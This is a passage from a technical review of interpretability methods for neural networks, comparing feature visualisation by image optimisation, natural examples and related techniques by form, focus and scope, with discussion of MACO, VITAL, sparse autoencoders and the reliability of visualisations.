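# Visual, textual and synthesised-sample explanations of neural network internals, compared by form, focus and scope

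## Units, activations and three questions to ask of an explanation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network performs well on a set of examples. The values of the weights do not show why the network labels one photograph a dog and another a fox. Interpretability research tries to explain such behaviour. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations to a human in understandable terms, though they admit that "explanation" remains elusive.

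In one branch of this research, researchers pick a small part of the network, try to find out what it responds to, and report the answer in three main ways. They optimise an image to excite the part, describe in words what it responds to, or use a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images or text) to make samples that excite it. A picture of swirling fur, the words "dog fur" and twenty realistic images of furry animals might all concern the same part of a network. Whether they are the same explanation depends on what the reader sees, which part of the network the explanation is about, and how much of that part's behaviour it covers.

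### One photograph in a classifier

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier from 2014 that was trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. It is old, but researchers have studied its internals in unusual detail, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work. Suppose someone gives it a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The photograph enters as a grid of pixels, with three colour values at each position. The network transforms this grid in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and outputs a new grid, usually with fewer positions but with several hundred numbers at each. The last layer outputs one score for each class, such as "beagle" or "fox", and a final function turns the scores into probabilities.

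Each number in those intermediate grids is the output of a neuron. A neuron multiplies the numbers in a small window of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In an image network of this type, many neurons share the same weights and differ only in where their window lies. Together they form a channel, a single detector that the network applies at every position of the image. For the photograph of the dog, a channel that responds to curved edges outputs high numbers along the outline of the back and numbers near zero over the lawn.

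The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes a neuron, at a single position, from a channel, which spans all positions. Most authors use "neuron" for both. For example, "neuron 4e:55" in InceptionV1 refers to channel 55 of layer mixed4e.

An activation is the number that a neuron outputs for a given input. For a whole layer, the activation is the list, or vector, of its neurons' outputs. This vector can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and a single neuron is the direction that puts all its weight on one axis. *Feature Visualization*, for example, adds a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics and gets a direction whose optimised image is a black-and-white mosaic. Researchers explain neurons, channels and directions with much the same tools, so the word "unit"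 will cover all three. Language models have no grid of image positions, but they compute a vector of activations for each word or word fragment, so the terms neuron, direction and activation apply to them too.

### From weights to meanings

The weights determine everything the network computes, but each weight only relates one unit to another. A weight of 0.4 from unit 88 in one layer to unit 12 in the next means that activity in unit 88 raises activity in unit 12. To tell whether this connection helps the network recognise dogs, a reader has to know what the two units respond to.

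Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where all the instructions are present but the programmer's variable names are gone. Neurons are roughly the variables, and an optimised image for a neuron is an automatic variable name. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, show how much these names help. They found strong positive weights laid out along a curve in the five-by-five grid that connects an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one of the same orientation. The later neuron therefore responds where short curved pieces line up into a longer curve. But they could interpret the weights this way only because they already knew what both neurons detected.

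The number of weights is also a problem. AlexNet, an image classifier that is small by later standards, has 62 million parameters. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, note that engineers can often delete all but a very small fraction of a network's weights with little or no loss in performance. Someone reading the weights one by one may therefore spend most of their time on weights that don't matter.

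Naming the units does not solve the problem, because many units have more than one meaning. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that these have no subtle property in common, since the optimised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Other units have a single meaning that takes several visual forms. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a "grocery store" neuron, which has to fire both for rows of produce and for a storefront. People can easily see how produce and a storefront are related, whereas the cats and cars are related only in the network. The distinction is not always this clear, and Olah and colleagues treat polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones.

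Olah and colleagues use a case from InceptionV1 to explain why training might produce such units. A middle layer contains a clean car detector, built from windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and argue that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. A space with n axes has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles, so features that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs, can share neurons. This sharing makes the network harder to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Räuker and colleagues add that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

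A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Given an activation vector x, it computes a list of coefficients f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, usually many more than x has entries, and rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Calling the rebuilt vector x̂, a common training objective is to minimise

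‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

where the squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises the use of many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Most coefficients therefore end up at or near zero for any one input. The hope is that each learned direction carries one meaning, so that what looked like a cat-and-car neuron resolves into a cat direction and a car direction. Nothing in the objective mentions meaning, however, and whether learned directions are easier to interpret than neurons is a matter for experiment.

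### Natural examples, and three alternatives to them

The obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to show the network many real inputs and see which ones activate the unit most. The method has a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers look for the preferred stimuli of individual brain cells (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). In a network, it takes one pass over a probing dataset, the set of inputs on which the researcher records activations. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) defines a unit's exemplars as all inputs x for which its activation f(x) exceeds a threshold η specific to that unit. Exemplars shown unaltered are natural examples.

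Natural examples are the baseline that every other method has to beat. They are easy to collect, and they are real inputs, undistorted by an optimiser or language model. They are also varied, and a researcher can choose inputs that activate a unit moderately as well as those that activate it most. *Feature Visualization* reports a unit whose optimised image, with eyes and downward curves, suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised images pointed to fur texture instead, and the natural examples supported this; one of them was a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Räuker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which natural examples helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthesised images did.

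They still have two weaknesses, the first of which is that they depend on the dataset. If the probing dataset contains no lighthouses, a unit that responds to lighthouses will seem to respond to something else, perhaps church towers, because the search returns whichever images in the dataset activate the unit most. Räuker and colleagues criticise dataset-based methods in general on these grounds, since such methods can be no better than the diversity of the examples and, where they use labels, the quality of the labels.

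The other weakness of natural examples is that they cannot separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without animals. If every lawn in the probing dataset had a cow or a dog on it, the strongest examples would fit "grass", "animals" and "grass near animals" equally well. Only photographs of empty lawns can rule out the first reading, and a researcher who looks only at the strongest examples will never see them. This is the main argument for making inputs instead of finding them. Olah and colleagues argue that when an optimiser builds an image from noise to raise a unit's activation, everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire more. This is slightly too strong, since the constraints that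 keep the image from turning into noise also shape it, but synthesised images do differ from found photographs in this respect.

Feature visualisation starts from an image of noise and changes its pixels, or its frequency components, step by step to raise a unit's activation. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) states the goal as finding the image x that maximises L(x) − λR(x). Here L is the summed activation of the chosen neurons, R is a regularising penalty, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

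A written description expresses the unit's behaviour as a single label, a logical formula, a phrase or a caption. *CoSy* (2024), which is about evaluating these descriptions, defines the method that produces them as a function that takes a neuron and returns a text from a set of possible texts.

A synthesised sample is a realistic input that a pretrained generative model produces while an algorithm steers it towards high activation in the network under study. *Feature Visualization* warns that the viewer may not know which parts of the sample came from that network and which came from the generator.

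### Form, focus and scope

An explanation can take the form of an optimised image, words, or a set of samples. The form matters because it affects how much the reader has to interpret. Zhang and colleagues rank explanations by how explicit they are, with logical rules at the top, and observe that people complete the less explicit kinds themselves, usually without noticing. Optimised images are among the less explicit kinds. Two people may look at the same image of fur and eyes, and one may conclude "dog" and the other "fur", with nothing in the image to show which is right. The word "fur" leaves no such ambiguity, though it may be the wrong description.

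An explanation's focus is the part of the network it covers, and whether it describes what excites that part or how that part affects the output. Räuker and colleagues describe removing neurons (ablation) as a way to test causal claims. If a neuron is the network's only detector of dogs, removing it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. But they also describe neurons that engineers can remove without consequence. Calling such a neuron a dog detector could be accurate about its inputs and still explain nothing about the network's decisions.

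Scope is the range of inputs and activation levels for which an explanation claims to hold. To support a wide scope for their explanation of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues assembled seven lines of evidence, including optimised images, natural examples, drawn curves at many orientations, and a set of hand-written weights that largely reproduced the behaviour. Even so, they concluded only that any stimulus other than curves must be rare or must excite the units more weakly. The definition includes activation levels because a unit can seem to represent different things at different levels. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, sorted the activations of neurons into ranges and explained each range separately. One neuron matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a label based only on its highest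 range would be false for the others.

A bare label such as "cat faces" for unit 4e:55 doesn't specify when it applies, so a reader will naturally assume it holds whenever the unit fires. That is false, because the unit also fires for the fronts of cars. The narrower description "at its strongest, often cat faces" may well be true.

### What the surveys mean by these words

The terms "form", "focus" and "scope" have no settled meaning in the literature. Zhang and colleagues sort methods along three dimensions: whether the method explains a finished network or changes the network or its training beforehand, what type of explanation it yields, and its focus, which runs from local to global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global one concerns the whole network. They use "focus" for the range of inputs an explanation covers, which other authors call "scope".

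*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses four dimensions: intent, object, presentation and methodology. Presentation is close to form but divides explanations differently. The survey puts heatmaps under "attention", written descriptions of neurons under "semantic unit", and generated images under "exemplar", along with prototypes and image patches. Object is defined as what the explanation focuses on, but it differs from focus in this report because its values are local, semi-local and global. Explanations of single neurons count as global because they concern the model rather than a particular image.

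*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) separates scope from focus. In its scheme, scope is local or global. Focus is behavioural if the method relates inputs to outputs, and mechanistic if it uncovers internal structures. The paper classifies sparse autoencoders as global and mechanistic.

Other surveys organise the field around a single question or around finer ones. Räuker and colleagues first classify methods by the part of the network they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or whole representations). In *FICNN*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) use six factors, including the modality of the feedback and how much of the architecture a method covers. They also criticise the field's confused terminology, and propose reserving "explanation" for the reasons behind a single prediction and "interpretation" for what a model has learned.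 By that definition, none of the three kinds compared here would be an explanation. This report still uses "explanation" for all three, because the proposal has not been adopted widely enough to justify abandoning the ordinary word.

| Survey | Nearest to form | Nearest to focus | Nearest to scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | type of explanation | "hidden semantics", one of the types | "focus", local to global |
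| Wan and colleagues | presentation | object, in part | object, local to global |
| Dhar and colleagues | how to deliver the explanation | focus, behavioural or mechanistic | scope, local or global |
| Räuker and colleagues | no separate dimension | part of the network | no separate dimension |
| Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas | feedback modality | architecture coverage | no separate dimension |

This report follows Dhar and colleagues in separating scope from focus, but makes both finer. "Mechanistic" does not distinguish a neuron from a learned direction, so focus here means the specific part being explained. "Global" is misleading for explanations of units, because it does not show how much of a unit's behaviour the explanation covers, which is a question of scope. For example, a label based on a neuron's twenty strongest examples is global in the sense of Wan and colleagues, since it concerns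 the model and no particular image, yet it may cover only a small part of what the neuron does.

### Two hard cases

A heatmap laid over a photograph colours the regions that contributed most to a result, for instance the dog's muzzle for the class "beagle". The definitions place it in a different category from the optimised images, which are "visual explanations". Its form is a real input with a mask on top. Its focus is usually the score of a class, although a researcher can compute the same kind of map for a unit inside the network. Its scope is one photograph, so a map that highlights the muzzle doesn't show which regions would matter in another photograph of a beagle, where the muzzle may not be visible.

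Suppose a researcher takes the fifty photographs that most strongly activate one unit and marks the region of each where the unit responds. Each marked photograph looks like a heatmap, but together they form a set of natural examples. Their focus is the unit, and they support a claim about its strongest responses across the whole probing dataset. A taxonomy based on appearance would miss the difference between this set and a heatmap.

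Mu and Andreas explained neurons with logical formulas that combine labels from a fixed list. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives the pattern as C₁ OR C₂ AND C₃. A formula's score is the area where the neuron fires and the formula is true, divided by the area where at least one of these holds. For example, if a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels, the label "cat" covers 900, and they share 500, then "cat" scores 500/1,400, or about 0.36. If "car" covers another 400 pixels and the neuron fires on 350 of them, "cat OR car" scores 850/1,450, or about 0.59.

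Zhang and colleagues could file such a formula under rules, because of its logic, or under hidden semantics, because it is about a neuron. Räuker and colleagues put it with the dataset-based methods. Under the definitions used here, its form is a written description, because it consists of words joined by connectives, and its focus is a neuron explained by what excites it. Unlike a single label, the formula can show that a neuron is polysemantic, but its scope is easy to overestimate because it looks like a law. The score depends on a threshold that turns activations into "fires" and "does not fire", so the formula does not distinguish weak from strong responses above the threshold and leaves out everything below it. It also cannot include concepts the annotators never labelled, so if they did not label whiskers, the best available formula for a whisker detector may well be "cat".

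## Feature visualisation by optimising an image

Unlike a logical formula, feature visualisation in its simplest form needs no labels and no photographs, only the network and a unit to explain. Erhan and colleagues introduced the search for the most activating image, known as activation maximisation, in 2009. The aim, as before, is to find

x* = arg max [L(x) − λR(x)]

with L for the unit's activation and λ for the weight of the penalty R on unnatural images. Much of the research since 2009 has been about R, or about ways to do without it.

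### The optimisation loop

The search starts from an image of random noise. A forward pass through the network gives the unit's activation for that image. A backward pass then gives the gradient, a list with one number for each colour value of each pixel, which measures how much the objective would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses gradients to change the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

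x ← x + η ∇ₓ[L(x) − λR(x)]

The step size η controls how much the pixel values change. With η at 0.05, a colour value with a gradient of 0.2 rises by 0.01, and one with a gradient of −0.2 falls by the same amount. The new image then goes through the network and the cycle repeats. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) ran this cycle for 256 steps in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

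The loop works for any kind of unit because L only has to be a number that changes smoothly with the pixels. For a neuron, L is the output at one position. For a channel, L is the sum of the outputs at all positions, so images for channels often repeat one motif across the whole frame. For a direction v, L is the dot product v · a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation vector.

For a class such as "beagle", L is usually the logit, the class's score before the final softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If L is the probability instead, the optimiser can raise it by removing evidence for other breeds, without adding anything that looks like a beagle. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from logits, but suggests that the softmax may also be harder to optimise through. Only L changes in all these cases, so an image that explains a single channel can look much like one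 that explains the network's final output.

### Why the plain version produces noise

With λ at zero, the loop does raise the activation, but the image looks like static. Most of the static is high-frequency, meaning that brightness alternates sharply from one pixel to the next. (Low frequencies are gradual changes across the whole image.)

One cause is the network's architecture. Many image networks shrink their grids by moving the window two positions at a time. If the window is three positions wide, every second position falls inside two windows and the others fall inside only one. In the backward pass, the positions inside two windows receive gradient contributions from both. The gradient therefore has a checkerboard pattern, and every update adds some of that pattern to the image. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of numbers, can have the same effect.

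Another likely cause is that training only shapes the network's responses to photographs, but almost all possible grids of pixels look nothing like photographs. Some of these grids excite a unit strongly for no reason that a person could recognise. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would barely notice but that make a network misclassify them. Fel and colleagues point out that the noisy patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which supports this account. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that the cause of the patterns is not fully understood.

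The noisy image solves the problem as stated, because it activates the unit strongly. But the network will hardly ever receive such an input in use, so the image explains little about how the network ordinarily behaves. Researchers therefore narrow the search to more natural images, and every way of doing this requires an assumption about what natural images are like.

### Smoothness, random shifts and frequency space

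The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation penalty adds them up:

R(x) = Σ (|xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|)

A checkerboard scores very high on this measure and a clear sky very low. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Both methods assume that neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, which is true of most of a photograph but false at edges. A penalty strong enough to remove the noise therefore also weakens edges, which many units in early layers respond to. A bilateral filter reduces this effect because it smooths the image while preserving strong edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers because earlier attempts had produced less recognisable images.

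Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. This maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions of the image. Noise often activates the unit only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's windows, so a shift of one pixel can ruin the effect, but the same shift leaves a dog's ear recognisable. The method assumes that whatever the unit detects survives small movements. This is a safe assumption for units that detect parts of objects, but perhaps less so for a unit that responds to a very fine texture.

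Frequency space offers a different approach. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform converts pixel values into the coefficients of these waves. Instead of changing pixels, the loop can change the coefficients z and then compute the image as

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse transform and w multiplies the coefficients of broad waves by larger factors than those of fine waves. An update of a given size then alters the broad patterns more. This does not rule out noise, and it does not change which image has the highest activation. It changes the route of the search, and so which of the many local maxima the search ends in. Optimisation researchers call this preconditioning. The factors rest on the statistics of photographs, in which broad waves carry most of the energy. *Feature Visualization* does something similar for colour,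 because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together.

A much stronger constraint is to search only among images that a pretrained generator can produce, but the results are then synthesised samples.

### MACO and the spectrum of natural images

These remedies worked well enough on InceptionV1, but not on deeper networks. According to Fel and colleagues, the Fourier method of 2017 needed at least a dozen transformations even for VGG, a classifier from 2014. It fails on large residual networks (ResNets) and vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, regardless of the number of transformations. To find out why, they optimised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ViT and compared the average spectrum with that of real ImageNet photographs. The optimised images had far more energy in the high frequencies, which did not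 happen with VGG. Favouring low frequencies early in the optimisation seems only to delay the noise in very deep networks.

MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) replaces the head start with a hard limit on the strength of each wave. It writes each wave's coefficient in polar form, z = re^(iφ), where the magnitude r is the wave's strength and the phase φ determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a large set of natural images and optimises only the phases. This prevents high-frequency noise from dominating the image, because the high frequencies never have more energy than they have on average in photographs. The method needs no λ, has half as many numbers to optimise, and uses only two transformations, random crops and added noise.

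Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitude because they assumed that people recognise objects mainly by phase. This assumption about human viewers doesn't show what the network uses.

When the images were made from a ResNet, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's images, against 20 to 64 per cent of the Fourier method's. MACO's images also helped people predict which of two pictures a unit would respond to more strongly, while the Fourier images did not help significantly.

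When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise, the logit the images reached more than doubled, from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less plausible. The most natural-looking image is therefore not the one that activates the unit most, which complicates the idea of a "preferred" image. A MACO image supports a narrower claim, that among images with an average spectrum this one activates the unit strongly and keeps doing so under cropping. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation might have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal something important, such as a spurious feature the network relies on. For instance, a unit that responds to fine wire mesh might be hard to depict with a magnitude spectrum averaged over dogs, lawns and skies.

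### VITAL, or matching real images inside the network

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents MACO as the modern form of feature visualisation. In *VITAL*, a paper for the computer vision conference ICCV, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) propose replacing activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in the network's intermediate layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of real reference images. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

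To compare distributions, VITAL sorts the activations of each channel. Suppose that a channel responds to eyes, and that for photographs of dogs its activations at four positions, sorted and averaged, are 6, 5, 0 and 0. An image covered in eyes might produce 9, 8, 7 and 6. VITAL pairs the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on, and computes the mean squared difference:

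(3² + 3² + 7² + 6²) / 4 = 25.75

Gradient steps that reduce this number will mostly remove the two surplus eyes, whereas ordinary activation maximisation would have kept all four and strengthened them. This is how VITAL avoids the repeated motifs of earlier methods. But sorting discards positions, so this loss allows an image to have the right parts in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues do report trouble with complex scenes such as ambulances, and unrealistic structure in an image of a Persian cat.

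Real images also include the surroundings of what the unit detects. If a unit detects beaks and most of the reference patches include grass, matching activations would reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation back through the network and assigns each earlier activation a share of it. Grass that does not contribute to the beak unit's activation gets a low score and should fade from the image.

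The comparison with earlier methods covered five networks. For the classifier ResNet50, the results for classes were:

| Method | Classified correctly by ResNet50 | Distance from real images (FID) | Classified correctly by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | n/a | n/a | 69.1% |

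DeepInversion (2020) also uses feature statistics but cannot depict inner neurons. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and a lower score is better. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text and was not used to make the images.

Görgün and colleagues write that VITAL's FID scores are better by more than an order of magnitude. That is true for some networks, but DeepInversion has the better FID on ResNet50, and also on DenseNet121 when FID is computed with DenseNet121's own features. FID is also a weak test here, because VITAL optimises something very similar. The CLIP scores are better evidence, and they show that VITAL's images are much easier for an outside model to recognise, nearly as easy as photographs. For the vision transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised them slightly more often than photographs (68.2 against 64.8 per cent).

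MACO's poor result calls for some caution. In earlier tests by Fel and colleagues, outside classifiers recognised most of its images, whereas here ResNet50 failed to recognise most of the images MACO generated from ResNet50 itself. The two comparisons used different ResNet versions, resolutions and code, and the gap between their results is wide enough to suggest that MACO is sensitive to such settings.

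The advantage is smaller for inner neurons. Görgün and colleagues compared generated images for 90 neurons with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. Their score is equivalent to the chance that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random one of those photographs. VITAL scored 0.56, slightly better than the photographs, while the Fourier method scored 0.31 and MACO 0.26. Oddly, these last two did worse than the photographs even though they were designed to maximise activation. This fits with the drop in activation that Fel and colleagues saw when they added crops and noise.

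Two user studies also favoured VITAL, but an image can be recognisable without being faithful to the network. The content of VITAL's images comes partly from the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references for a class with 20 images from outside it, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, and references picked without regard to the unit gave incoherent results. The method therefore depends partly on a dataset, as natural examples do. The relevance scores can also make an image more faithful but less readable. For the class "agaric", a mushroom, adding them removed almost everything but the cap and the colour of the spores, which may well be what the network uses but made the image look less like a mushroom.

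### Visualising features of a diffusion model

The networks discussed so far classify images. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise over many time-steps. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The ordinary optimisation loop does not suit such a model, because the same unit can play different roles early and late in the process, and the model takes a noisy latent as input. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (May 2026) proposed latent visualisation by optimisation in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* to deal with both problems. They used it on one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly on features from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on that layer.

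The method has four stages. First, Szokalski and Modrzejewski find when each feature is active. They run the model on its training set, record the 20 strongest features at every time-step, and pick up to three time-steps at which the feature being visualised appears most often. Second, they generate a starting image by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model produces an image. Third, they optimise the latent with 100 steps of gradient ascent. Penalties keep the latent's values in the range the decoder can handle, and they can add noise to match the model's usual input at that time-step. Finally, they compare the optimised images by eye with natural examples and steered images.

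The most interesting case is feature 9984. Its natural examples have no object or texture in common, but the optimised images show coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right, at every time-step tested and from different random starts. The natural examples share this diagonal arrangement, though it is easy to overlook until one has seen the strokes. Optimised images have an advantage here because people comparing twenty natural examples usually look for shared objects rather than a shared composition.

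The diagonals probably came from the optimisation itself rather than from the starting image, since the steered images for feature 9984 had no consistent diagonal structure. The starting image does matter a great deal in general, because without steering the optimisation collapsed into noise for every unit tested.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski also ran the method on the layer's raw channels and got much less coherent images. One channel's image mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its natural examples showed various animals. The researchers attribute the incoherence to polysemantic channels and call the results adversarial maxima, noting that the channel's activation reached 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. But feature 9984 reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Both images are about equally far outside the normal range, so only agreement with natural examples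 separates the good visualisation from the bad one.

That agreement is a matter of judgement, because the evaluation is entirely qualitative. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also chose the settings by judging which images looked better, and for one feature, changing them turned a muddy texture into something like cables. They take this as a sign that regularisation can help the search escape an uninterpretable maximum. It could also mean that the researcher's taste has some influence on what a feature seems to represent. The cable-like image matched the natural examples, which supports their reading, but the study covers only one model and one layer and reports no measured success rate.

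### Why words are harder than pixels

The optimisation loop depends on small changes. A pixel can get one per cent brighter and the result is still an image, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "sofa" to "couch". A language model converts each word into a vector, which an optimiser can change smoothly, but the resulting vector will almost certainly not match any word.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, adapted this method to BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 items and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers. An earlier method had forced the optimised input to converge to actual words. Baeumel and colleagues instead let the optimiser use any mixture of vocabulary items, then checked which word was closest to the result. They did this for 924 neurons,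 optimising a single word position without a regulariser.

The optimised inputs activated the neurons at 42.5 on average, about 33 times the 1.28 reached by the best real word. They were also far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the closest one, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit" in the same space. For one neuron, the three words closest to the optimised input were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails". For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

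Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that explaining a neuron by its most activating word captures only about 3 per cent of what the neuron can do. The second conclusion is questionable because BERT in ordinary use receives only vectors that come from words, so an activation of 42.5 may never occur. Similarly, static activates an image unit more than photographs do, but nobody concludes that photographs are the wrong way to describe the unit. Baeumel and colleagues say their inputs may be adversarial, and suggest regularisers that pull the search towards real words. Their test also used one word at a time, so it could not have found a neuron that responds to a phrase or to a word in context.

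They had more success with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised an input for the whole group. The word closest to the optimised input was the original one in 67 per cent of cases with 250 neurons, but never with 10. The test is somewhat circular, as they admit, since the word itself determined the group. It shows that the loop can recover a word from a language model if the target contains enough information about it, but this is little help in finding out what a single unknown neuron responds to.

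### Whether the images can be trusted

Feature visualisation is supposed to explain how a network processes natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. If an optimised image of a cat activates the "cat" output in the same way as a photograph of a cat, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers. They made images for the class outputs of InceptionV1 with the 2017 Fourier method, and measured how strongly each layer's activations for these images correlated with its activations for photographs. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

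The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no more similar to those for an optimised cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images.

Some of the difference is harmless. An optimised image has strange colours and no ordinary background, so early layers, which respond to edges and colours, are bound to differ. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects, should not differ so much, and this is hard to dismiss. But they tested only one network, one method and class outputs, where the optimiser can use the whole depth of the network to find an unusual route. An image for a unit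 in an early layer may well do better. VITAL matches activations in intermediate layers directly, so it would have an advantage in such a check, and a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for MACO. Geirhos and colleagues add that a method which passes the check may still be unreliable in other ways.

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when a visualisation is guaranteed to be informative. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation would give the reader the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values, f_max and f_min. The reader then has to predict f(x) for a new image x. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general no strategy has a better guarantee.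 For any strategy and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualisation for which the strategy is off by at least half the range. The reader can't even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Different functions can have identical visualisations. Take the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels with values between 0 and 1. Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are the same. But if only the first pixel is white, one function returns 0.9 and the other 0.1. Since visualisations can't distinguish even these simple functions, they can't reliably explain a deep network without further knowledge of it. Full guarantees hold only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If a function is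 known to change slowly enough, the reader can at least tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem is correct, and it means that an optimised image cannot be read as a complete description of a unit. But it concerns the worst case, so it does not show that visualisations mislead about the units that training produces, which are a small and unusual selection from all possible functions. The argument also applies to real photographs, since a reader who knows only a unit's activations for twenty photographs has no guarantee about its activation for the twenty-first.

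Someone who controls a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images stays practically the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on these visualisations.

Proponents of feature visualisation never meant it to be used alone. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined it with attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributed to a result. For a photograph of a Labrador, their interface shows an optimised image for each active channel, such as one for floppy ears, and that channel's effect on the classification. They had also checked what the neurons mean against natural examples at many levels of activation.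 They think it can be useful to treat a unit as a floppy-ear detector even if it detects floppy ears imperfectly.

This answers the theorem well, because the theorem assumes a reader who knows only the extremes. Natural examples at moderate activations supply much of the missing information, at least for inputs similar to the examples. It answers the check on InceptionV1 less well, because a visualisation that reflects an unusual route through the network adds little to the other evidence and may distort how people read it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the visualisations suggest. This worked for feature 9984, where the optimised images suggested diagonals and the natural examples, on a second look, contained them.

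## Written descriptions of a unit

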